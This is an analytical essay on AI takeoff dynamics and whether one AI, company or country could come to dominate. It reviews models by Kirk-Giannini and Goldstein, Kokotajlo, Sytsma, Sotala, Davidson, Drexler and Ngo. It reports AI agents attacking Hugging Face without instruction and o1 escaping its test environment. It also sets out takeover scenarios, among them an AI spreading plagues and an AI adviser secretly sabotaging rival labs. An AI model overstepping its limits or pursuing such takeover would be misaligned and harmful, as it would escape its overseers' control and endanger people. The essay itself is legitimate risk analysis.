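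- attack time, which is how long an AI needs after takeoff to prepare and carry out an attack;
- defence time, which is how long an AI needs after takeoff to protect itself;
- lag time, which is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.

The leader can attack once its takeoff and the attack time are over. The follower is safe after the lag, its own takeoff and the defence time. If both takeoffs take equally long, their length cancels out, and the leader wins if

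attack time < lag time + defence time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore conclude that the length of the takeoff has no effect on polarity. If the lag is 60 days, polarity is the same whether both takeoffs last a week or ten years. They also reject Bostrom's claim that a takeoff which speeds up towards the end favours the leader.

This seems to contradict the argument from speed, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that an attack always succeeds unless the other side has finished its defence, so a leader that is 400 times as capable does no better than one that is 2.5 times as capable. The paper acknowledges that without this assumption, the shape of the takeoff could matter again. The second is that each length of time can be set separately. Whatever makes a takeoff faster would probably also make attacks and defences faster, and might or might not shorten the lag.

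Martin's two extremes show why this matters. The first row below is one of the draft's examples, with days as the unit, and the other two rows are faster versions of it.

| | Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 51 | 150 | 75 | 150 is more than 126, so both survive |
| Everything ten times faster | 5.1 | 15 | 7.5 | 15 is more than 12.6, so both survive |
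| Only the AIs ten times faster | 51 | 15 | 7.5 | 15 is less than 58.5, so the leader wins |

If everything speeds up equally, the number of powers left at the end stays the same. If the AIs get faster and the lag doesn't shrink, a race that would have left two powers leaves one. So speed affects polarity in this model too, but only relative to the other quantities.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the leader has a good chance of winning, and is certain to win if defence takes longer than attack or if its rivals' lag alone is longer than the attack time. In one of their illustrations, expecting a lag of months and an attack of days gives a probability of at least 92 percent that there is a single winner. They chose those expectations as an illustration, so the figure isn't a forecast. They draw on cybersecurity to argue that attack might be quicker than defence. If an attacker and a defender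 each find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. With enough effort, though, a defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, so the advantage may move to the defence as both sides invest more.

An AI that can win still has to decide whether attacking is worth the risk. If *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

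*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking.

Suppose a power values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 40 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if its chance of success is above 40 percent. If failure would bring heavy retaliation and is valued at −200, it needs a chance above 80 percent. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than doing nothing, any chance of success is enough.

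Some multipolar outcomes are more stable than the timing alone would suggest. A leader that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to defend itself and less reason to attack, because somebody else may strike first. Having more rivals also makes it harder for one AI to dominate. If an AI has a 90 percent chance against each of five rivals, and the chances are independent, it has only a 59 percent chance of beating them all. But very similar rivals would share weaknesses, so one successful method might work on all five. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making AIs more varied, punishing failed attacks and giving AIs goals that don't require unlimited resources.

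The model's weakest assumption may be that the AIs can't bargain. War harms both sides, so two rational opponents can usually find a deal that leaves each better off than fighting would. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that AIs would have reasons to lie about their strength and to break their promises, and that the follower has no reason to make concessions to a leader that could attack it anyway. But if AIs could prove to each other that they would keep a deal, as in *AI 2027*, they might divide the world or merge without a fight. Their deal could leave several powers or one, and the model doesn't help predict which.

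The model also covers only fights between AIs, so it leaves out existing armed forces. In the model, a follower can rarely win by attacking because it has to catch up first, but a government with missiles can attack without waiting for its own superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which America is on course to get superintelligence three months before China, and China considers striking American data centres before it is too late. Wide agreement that a fast takeoff would produce one winner could therefore start a war that prevents the takeoff.

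### When the leader can't control its own AI

To become dominant, a leading project would also have to keep control of its AI. An AI that could overrule every government could presumably overrule its developer too. The United States decided how its atomic bombs were used in 1945, but a developer can't assume it would have the same control over a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents, which were far weaker than a superintelligence, attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

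Losing control of AI changes who holds power and may change the number of poles. If the leader's AI is one agent and escapes its developer's control, a fast takeoff could still leave a single power, as in the classic story. But a company may run several AIs with conflicting aims. If its managers can no longer switch them off, the AIs might cooperate, or they might become rivals, with none able to overrule the others. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that one to five companies might each have one to three leading AIs, each running as a million copies, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. If so, even if one company won the race, there could be three powers.

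A leader that takes this danger seriously has a reason to slow down and check its AI, but doing so would shorten its lead if its rivals carried on. With a four-month lead and a two-week doubling time, a two-month pause would cut its advantage from about 400 times to about 20 times. A developer only seven weeks ahead would fall behind during the same pause.

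## How one power could come to dominate after a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff gives followers years to copy the leader, so people usually expect several powers to remain. Daniel Kokotajlo argued against this in a 2019 post for AI Impacts. He accepted Paul Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI or AI project would become able to take over the world.

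Kokotajlo was fairly confident that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. A squadron's only concern in a dogfight with planes 30 years older would be running out of ammunition. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910.

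If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress during takeoff is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

The historical evidence that a technological lead lets one power dominate is weaker than it looks. A German army from a later decade, sent back to 1910, would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts because the industry that supplied it didn't exist yet. The United States had an enormous technological lead over the Taliban and still lost Afghanistan to them.

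Kokotajlo also had to explain why nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. As he remembered it, Britain tried to keep its early machinery to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs out. A whole economy has a great many secrets to keep for decades, whereas an AI company would only have to keep its own for a few years. He imagined the leading companies going quiet and living on money from investors or governments. One of them starts a year ahead, and leaks cut its lead to six months, which he said would by then be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. (His own multipliers give 5 to 50 years, and 5 is well short of the 30 he needed.)

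### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake that none of his commenters had noticed. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a company's clock-time lead with its lead in ideas, a kind of capability lead measured by the number of discoveries the company has that its rival lacks.

Suppose a company has 300 ideas that nobody else has. If the rest of the world finds 100 ideas a year, the company is three years ahead. If AI then makes research ten times faster, the rest of the world finds 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas put the company only 0.3 years ahead.

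At the old pace of 100 ideas a year, a decisive 30-year lead would have been 3,000 ideas. At ten times that pace, the three-year lead that Kokotajlo's argument requires is also 3,000 ideas. A company that is three years ahead when the takeoff starts has a hoard of only 300 ideas, so it has to make that hoard ten times larger during the takeoff. Kokotajlo had assumed that such a company had a reasonable chance of staying three years ahead. He now thought that, if most progress came from outside the company, staying three years ahead would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

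The same mistake is easy to make with the seven-month gap between Chinese and American models. If progress were 100 times faster than the industrial pace, a seven-month gap would equal 58 years of progress at the industrial pace, but the gap may not still be seven months once progress has sped up that much.

Whether the leading project keeps its lead in clock time depends on where it gets its ideas. For the case in which every project keeps its discoveries to itself, Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them might grow from 14 metres when the second car sets off to 77 metres seven seconds later, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

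Real companies learn a great deal from each other. Kokotajlo therefore supposed that 90 percent of the leader's new ideas came from public discoveries. Suppose the leader starts 300 ideas ahead. Each year, 900 public ideas reach both companies, the leader finds another 100 for itself, and the follower finds 80. After a year, the leader is 320 ideas ahead, but the follower is gaining 980 ideas a year, so it is only about four months behind.

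A reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". He suggested checking whether the number of years' lead needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in new ideas per year, but nobody in the discussion had the data.

If the reader is right, part of the original argument still holds. A leader whose hoard grows from 300 ideas to 320 is getting closer to dominance even though its lead in clock time has collapsed. But it needs 3,000, and at 20 more ideas a year, getting there would take more than a century.

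A leader that does much more of the research could build a large lead far sooner. Suppose the world finds 10,000 ideas a year, and one company finds 3,000 of them and keeps them secret. That company can use all 10,000 while its rival can use only the other 7,000, so its lead grows by 3,000 ideas a year. If it started 300 ideas ahead, it would be 3,000 ahead in about eleven months. This fits Kokotajlo's revised view that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate. The case for a single winner now depends on research being very concentrated, which is a much stronger assumption than that one company has a normal commercial lead.

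### An economic lead that feeds itself

A leader can also accumulate money and machines. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies whose AI can do any job a person can. A leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedbacks within the economy keep widening its lead, so that the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter. Sytsma leaves open whether the leader would turn this advantage into political or military control.

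The model tracks three main gaps between the leader and the follower:

- technology quality, or how much their AI raises productivity;
- deployment, or how widely they use it;
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy needed to run it.

When investment responds slowly to profits, the model also tracks a gap in ordinary capital, such as factories.

A leading power that uses AI widely gains data and experience that improve its AI, and better AI is worth using more widely. Wider use and better AI both raise the leader's income, which pays for more hardware. The follower copies technology, adopts AI itself and builds its own data centres. The leader's advantage grows if these feedbacks are stronger than the follower's efforts to catch up.

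If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations describe the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z*:

*dx/dt* = −*ax* + *βz*

*dz/dt* = *ρx* − *bz*

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which the follower closes each gap, *β* is how strongly deployment improves the technology, and *ρ* is how strongly better technology increases deployment. If *a* and *b* are positive, the leader pulls away when *βρ* is greater than *ab*.

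Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.2, so that *ab* is 0.04 and either gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing added to it. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the leader pulls away, even though neither gap would widen without the other.

In this model, an intelligence explosion means that *a* is negative. Better AI then helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, and the gap widens regardless of *β* and *ρ*.

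A hardware shortage limits how fast the leader can deploy its AI but can also protect the lead, because the richer economy can afford more data centres. If *μ* is how strongly income raises investment in hardware and *c* is the rate at which the follower closes the hardware gap, the leader pulls away when *βμ* is greater than *a*(*c* − *μ*). This version assumes that investment in ordinary capital responds quickly. If *a* and *c* are both 0.2 and *β* is 0.3, the follower catches up when *μ* is 0.05 but not when it is 0.1. Sytsma treats these values of *μ* as roughly equivalent to spending 5 and 10 percent of national output on AI infrastructure.

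### What happened in the simulations

Most of these quantities are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The leader's initial advantages lasted between 3 and 24 months before fading.

| Length of head start | Investment | Follower catches up | Gap widens, but to less than 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
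| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made hardly any difference to whether the gap kept widening, but it had a large effect on how wide the gap became. The middle group is less dramatic than the word "decisive" suggests, because the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years. A 100-fold gap is another matter. A leader of that size could spend a tenth of its income on hardware and still outspend the follower's whole economy ten to one. (The model measures income per person, so this comparison assumes similar populations.)

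Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and 2 through the loop between deployment and learning. Sytsma finds that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance.

The explosion's 96 percent share of these runs depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The technology gap's own growth rate was equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so about five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500, should have included an explosion. Nearly 80 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the remaining 1,500. The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess, because it assumes that a quarter of the leader's speed-up in software would remain after rivals copied it.

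In the model, extreme dominance is possible but fairly unlikely within 20 years if takeoff happens without an explosion. When it did happen, it usually came later than in the runs with an explosion, where it took about ten years on average.

Sytsma also tested whether intervening once the leader was five times as rich could prevent a 100-fold gap. One intervention, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Another, "ecosystem containment", uses standards, government purchasing rules and limits on platform access to stop the leader's AI from spreading through other countries.

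| Intervention | Strength | 100-fold gaps prevented, with an explosion | 100-fold gaps prevented, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs, but the difference is large. Chip restrictions can break a loop that runs through data centres but do much less against AI that is already improving itself. In the cases it failed to prevent, strong denial still caused an average delay of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. Acting earlier also helped, and strong denial that began while the gap was still small prevented about a quarter of the explosion cases.

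The simulations can't show whether a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could carry out such a policy. Sytsma represents each intervention by changing the model's parameters, without asking who controls the chip factories or what the leader would do in response.

The model also leaves out alliances, and it assumes that catching up gets no easier as the gap grows. If it did get easier, many of the widening gaps would eventually level off, though perhaps at a very large size. Another strong assumption is that AI can perfectly replace human labour. In an appendix, Sytsma shows that relaxing this assumption wouldn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage, but would probably change its timing.

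Finally, the model leaves out alignment failures, misuse and loss of control, so every AI in it does what its operators want. This makes the results a poor guide to the overall danger, but they do show that an economy could become dominant using obedient AI tools that have no goals of their own.

### Gaining control through one ability or one government

An AI might not need to be ahead in everything to dominate. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala argues that a hard takeoff would be enough to give an AI a decisive advantage, but isn't required. The AI's ability to attack in some area only has to exceed humanity's ability to defend itself there. In his example, an AI that is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at running factories releases plagues, then uses drone factories it bought legally to take over what is left.

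Sotala thinks a fairly small edge could be enough for an AI to dominate if attack is easier than defence, since defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. But the AI also has to be able to rebuild. If it still relied on people to run its power stations, killing them would shut it down too. A slow takeoff could remove this dependence as companies automate more of the infrastructure, though it would also give people time to improve their defences. The AI's plan would also depend on its goals. An AI with the goal of calculating digits of pi might accept any number of deaths, while one that cared about the happiness of people now alive would need a less destructive and probably more difficult plan.

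AI systems could gain power through gradual automation, without an attack. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes companies replacing workers with AI because it is cheaper, faster or more reliable. As they automate the easy tasks, the remaining bottlenecks require more adaptable AI, so companies have a reason to develop it and hand over more control. Eventually AI systems run large parts of society. This leaves one dominant power only if the systems act together or a single organisation controls them, and gradual automation doesn't guarantee either.

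*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) includes a story in which Google starts to follow the advice of an AI that helps with product launches and strategy. The advice makes Google more powerful, and the company takes increasingly questionable actions that society is too weak to stop. Code written by the AI quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects until Google is the dominant world power. The AI never has to escape, because an adviser with a good enough record can be in control without formal authority. Elsewhere, Sotala imagines employees who won't risk their jobs by disagreeing with an AI that has never been wrong.

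A company this strong would still have to deal with governments. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that the company wouldn't have to fight the United States, because it could take over the American government through lobbying and activism, with AI making both more effective, and perhaps some "skullduggery". He usually imagines that the company's AIs have already taken control of it. An AI-enabled coup would be a more direct way to get the same result.

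Capturing a government would give the company an army and help it keep its lead. The company could already keep its own work secret, but with a government's powers it could also stop every other firm in the country from selling technology abroad.

### How leads wear away

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which raises output further. Growth then gets faster as the economy gets larger, so a larger economy's lead over a smaller one keeps growing.

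Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its size. If the larger initially grows by 5 percent a year, it is twice as large as the smaller after 10 years and 11 times as large after 19. For the first decade, neither grows faster than about 10 percent a year. A takeoff could therefore begin slowly and still leave one economy far ahead of the other.

This calculation leaves out trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow the American one. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to win this way. He thinks AI could plausibly raise the United States above that share, and notes that the United States and its allies together already exceed it.

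The leader would also lose imports it needs, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson doesn't think this would necessarily stop the leader. If its economy were doubling every few weeks, it might accept a few weeks of slower growth in return for lasting dominance.

He is more worried about copying. The leader has to discover new technology, while everyone else can learn from what it sells and publishes. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model was enough to make similar systems easier to build. Rivals can train their models on the outputs of a model available online, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

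The leader's own companies would also have good reasons to spread the technology, because most of the world's workers and factories are abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build advanced robots in existing factories there. Those robots, and the robots they built, would be in Germany. The US government could forbid such deals, but American companies would lose a great deal of money and perhaps lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to prevent copying, and he doesn't know whether it would make that effort.

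Countries don't always copy technology quickly. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a forum post, notes that income per person was about five times higher in Britain than in Mali in 1800, and is about 25 times higher today. But Japan and China caught up rapidly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. A country with its own AI laboratories and chip industry is probably more like Japan than Mali, so the main rivals should be harder to leave behind than the rest of the world.

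In the comments on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argues that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, so if the leader is progressing at 100 times the normal rate, a rival that takes a year to copy a product will be a century of normal progress behind. He also expects spying to become harder once AIs do all the sensitive work, because there will be no employees left to recruit.

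Davidson replies that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since the copier has clues to start from. He and Kokotajlo are imagining different situations. Davidson assumes that the followers have good AI too, and Kokotajlo agrees that copying might then be almost 100 times faster. Kokotajlo is thinking of a country that has superintelligence for months while the others have only people or much weaker AI. A lead of a few months is unlikely to produce that situation unless the takeoff is fast, so Kokotajlo's reply does little to support the argument that one power could dominate after a slow takeoff.

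Followers can also work together. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder in AI research than in trade, because he thought progress in AI depended on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition could be seen as just another project, and might gain the decisive advantage itself. But a slow takeoff gives governments years to negotiate, and they don't have to share research to hold the leader back. A company that makes essential chip equipment could refuse to supply the leader for six months and do business with the leader's rival instead. Kokotajlo doubts this would work against a superintelligence, which could buy the company, hack it or hire away its staff.

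The winning coalition might then break up. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the remaining 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason not to join. A shared ideology might hold the group together, or AI might help its members make promises they couldn't break. Without something like that, or a binding treaty, the coalition could produce nearly all of the world's output and still not be a single pole, because its members could leave whenever they wanted.

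## Can many AI services drive a takeoff without a single agent?

Sytsma's simulations show how one economy might come to dominate using AI tools with no goals of their own, but they don't model how the tools become capable enough for this. In the classic story, AI becomes that capable because a single agent keeps rewriting itself. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks the agent is unnecessary. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that an intelligence explosion could come from many AI services, each performing bounded tasks on request. He calls his model Comprehensive AI Services.

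Drexler had taken a similar position on nanotechnology. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that Drexler wanted people to develop it as a precise form of manufacturing rather than as machines that copy themselves.

### Research as a set of tasks

The argument for a takeoff driven by services goes roughly like this.

1. AI research consists of many different tasks, such as inventing training methods, searching for better network designs, building benchmarks, designing chips and testing the results. None of them requires a system that can do everything.
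2. People do these tasks now. If AI can eventually do any task that people do, it can do these.
3. A bounded system can do each one. It receives a problem and a budget of time and computing power, returns an answer and stops.
4. The answers include better methods and tools, which developers use to build the systems for the next round.
5. As AI takes over more of the tasks, each hour of human work yields more progress, with no obvious limit.

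No system in this loop has to modify itself. A program that searches for network designs produces a separate network, which developers may later use to help write a better search program. Parts of the loop already existed in 2017, when researchers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a numerical reward) to find better network designs and training algorithms. People still had to decide what the programs should search through.

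General ability can also be spread across many services. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operations. One service asks the staff what they need, another proposes designs, others criticise and test the proposals, and another monitors the finished product. None of these services can do everything, but together they can supply a new service whenever somebody asks for one. Drexler thinks that general intelligence, in practice, is this ability to supply new services on request.

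A service can also know a great deal without having long-term aims. A better translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would still end once it had translated the text.

People change as they get better at a job, but AI developers can separate learning from doing. They can collect data from a thousand self-driving cars, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car. A thousand cars gather as much experience in a day as one car would in nearly three years, so a car that modified itself using only its own experience would learn far more slowly.

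AI services that do AI research could speed up AI development, but progress would accelerate only if the services got better at research faster than the research got harder. The same is true of any other intelligence explosion. Dividing the work among services might make acceleration less likely if passing results between them wasted a lot of time, or more likely if thousands of them could work in parallel.

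If people had to approve every step, the loop couldn't run much faster than they work. Drexler replies that basic research on algorithms needs little human guidance because its results don't directly affect the outside world. Products do need guidance, but their developers would have to find out what customers want anyway, and can do that outside the fastest part of the loop. In practice, AI development is less separate from the outside world than this suggests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test, so an accident during development can affect the outside world without anyone releasing a product.

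The argument leaves polarity open. Drexler thinks automated research could remain spread across many groups, but that rapid progress with privately owned tools could also put one group far ahead.

### Possible, likely and safer

Drexler thinks that services could drive a takeoff, that AI development is likely to go this way, and that this path would be safer. A reader can reasonably accept the first claim and reject the other two.

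His strongest case is that many AI services could drive a takeoff without a single agent. A self-improving agent would have to do every task in an AI research programme, and putting those tasks inside one agent doesn't make any of them easier. So anyone who thinks the agent could do them should find it hard to deny that a collection of systems could too.

Drexler's forecast depends on incentives. Customers pay for tasks such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single task needs every ability. Drexler also points out that an AI would have to be good at AI development before it could improve itself enough to take over the world. Its developers could use that skill to speed up their ordinary research, and would have little practical reason to confine it to an agent. But scientific curiosity is also a reason to build general agents, and he expects somebody to do so "unless actively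 prevented". He thinks services would make such agents easier to build. His forecast is mainly that very capable services will come before general agents.

He expects services to be safer because developers can test the components separately, compare rival proposals and use some systems to look for faults in the work of others. He also expects training for efficiency to remove any computation that a task doesn't need, which would leave a component with no spare computation for planning world domination.

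These safeguards require systems that differ from one another and can act as independent checks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, so having many systems is not enough to get the benefits Drexler describes. He also warns that services could empower criminals, produce addictive products and develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

### Whether services could keep up with agents

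Ngo broadly agrees that AI services will replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AI, but he doubts that services will remain competitive after that. He thinks very powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weaker ones would be hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how to split that work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. An AI might still have separate parts, but training would probably find better parts than people could design. If nobody knew what each part did, calling the parts services wouldn't make them safer, just as calling the lobes of a person's brain services wouldn't make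 that person harmless.

Ngo also expected many services to need the same basic faculties, in which case it would be more efficient to build one system that had them all and could learn new tasks quickly.

Drexler accepts that end-to-end training, which teaches a system to go from raw inputs to final results without hand-designed steps, can work very well for a particular task. But he sees no reason to think it would be the best way to teach one system both witty conversation and skilful driving. A car trained only on roads may rarely have encountered children chasing balls, but a separate model of human behaviour could learn about them from playgrounds, and other systems could use that model too.

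Language models have settled part of this dispute in Ngo's favour. The same model can translate, summarise text, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler reassessed his report after the release of GPT-4 and acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He wrote that language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated than a collection of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed.

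But he kept most of his model. Developers can fit a general language model to a narrow role with extra training and written instructions, so general ability can support specialised work. He also noted that a language model can learn a great deal about the world without pursuing goals in it. This didn't reassure him much, because a model that has learned to imitate people can also imitate a dangerous agent if somebody prompts it to.

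This assessment seems fair. Ngo was right that a single system could provide the abilities that many tasks need, but using the same model for everything doesn't give its copies a common goal.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern criticises a stricter proposal, in which AI only provides information and people carry out every action. Gwern's economic argument is that people would slow the process down. If human oversight takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, a faster program can at most double the overall speed. As AI gets faster, companies therefore gain more by removing the person.

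The person may also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, human players at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that being able to act makes AI more intelligent. An AI that chooses which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also match any tool by limiting itself to answering questions, and it can do better wherever other actions help. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful.

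These are strong arguments against keeping a person involved in every step, but they are weaker against Drexler's model, because his services can act and some of them can be agents with bounded tasks. A program that chooses its own experiments is already an agent in Gwern's sense, even if it stops when the experiments are finished, so giving a service more freedom to act doesn't have to mean giving it a goal that lasts beyond the task.

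The harder problem for Drexler is who decides what the services should do. Drexler expects competition to push people to hand over quick tactical decisions, but not strategic ones, because strategy involves higher stakes, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. Ngo replies that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. It might combine its services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. (According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models.)

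In the discussion of Ngo's comments, one reader argued that a person could check an AI's plans without slowing the company down much. Ngo answered that the AI would then effectively be the chief executive and the person would be like a board of directors. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but only if it notices that something is wrong.

### Where goals could come from

Even if every service has a bounded task, training might produce a system with wider aims. Ngo is particularly concerned about the service that manages the others. To combine them for any task, it would need a broad understanding of the world and would probably have to carry out long-term plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the manager from bounded services too, so the argument returns to whether such a system could compete.

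*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the broader claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers want. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is good evidence that a model can take initiative, but weaker evidence that it has lasting goals, since o1 was still trying to complete its assigned task.

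A bounded task can be dangerous even without such goals, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The task may not limit the resources an AI uses to complete it. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking that an AI told to play the best possible game of chess might turn every available resource into chess-playing machinery.

Drexler proposes limiting the time and resources a service can use, as well as its task. A service with a tight deadline would waste effort by acquiring power. This should help, but only if the limits hold. OpenAI's agents also had budgets, and these didn't prevent the attack.

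Some useful tasks would also be very hard to bound. Drexler imagines someone using reinforcement learning to maximise the flow of money into a set of bank accounts, and giving the system full access to the internet. The system might bet that a company's share price will fall, then crash a power grid to make sure it does. Drexler describes people building such agents as a particularly difficult problem.

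If somebody will eventually build a dangerous agent, the value of AI services depends partly on how people use them beforehand. Drexler proposes using very capable services to simulate attacks and design defences, then deploying those defences before the agent exists. Surveillance would detect threats, and security systems would have ample resources to stop them. An agent that could overpower today's world might be unable to overpower a world with these defences.

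This plan is much more convincing if takeoff is slow. A project trying to gain power might build an agent before the defences were ready, and Ngo doubts that countries would coordinate well enough to stop it. He also expects unified agents to eventually overtake collections of services, because they would have a more efficient structure and work harder at improving themselves.

The order in which services appear matters too. A reader of Ngo's comments suggested that harmful services might need only narrow technical skill, while many protective ones would need broad judgement. In that case, attacks could arrive before defences even without a unified agent.

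### How laboratories automate research

In 2026 AI was doing a large part of the work inside AI laboratories, so it is possible to compare these arguments with what the companies report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck. This is the problem that Gwern predicted, although the people are still there. (The Decoder's headline about the same report, from June, gives the share as over 90 percent.)

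Anthropic described several possible futures in that report. It sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps improving but people still choose the direction. The Decoder writes that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Another scenario is full recursive self-improvement.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company also reports running tens of thousands of agents at once, but these could be either separate services or parts of one coordinated effort.

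OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

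| Feature of AI research in 2026 | Closer to |
|---|---|
| People set the research priorities | Services |
| AI systems work on well-defined tasks | Services |
| People supervise the work and review code | Services |
| The same general model does many kinds of work | Agents |
| AI systems carry out tasks that would take a person days | Agents |
| AI leads a growing share of the work | Agents |

This still looks more like a large set of services than one self-improving agent, but the services are much more general than Drexler expected in 2019, and they are becoming more independent. The change in Claude's role took only six months.

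However, none of these features shows whether the systems have goals that last beyond their tasks. A model could lead a project for a month and have no preference about what happened afterwards, while another could try to influence how developers trained its successor even if it spent only ten minutes fixing a program. To tell these cases apart, a laboratory would have to study what its models try to do across separate tasks, as well as how much work they can do alone.

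These figures are also the companies' reports on their own work. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much Claude was leading, and both companies could benefit commercially from a reputation for AI that can do research. The figures are useful evidence of how the laboratories organise their work, but they are not independent measurements of how much AI speeds it up.

### Catastrophe without one agent in charge

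Andrew Critch's post describing the Flash Economy also contains a story called the "Production Web". In it, several technology companies sell software that helps managers run their businesses. The software works so well that managers let it direct their staff. Companies gradually automate jobs at every level, including the chief executive's, and companies that automate less fall behind.

The automated companies trade more and more with each other, especially in materials, construction, energy and manufacturing. Eventually they can make everything they need without outside suppliers. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software, so the companies keep improving the AI that runs them.

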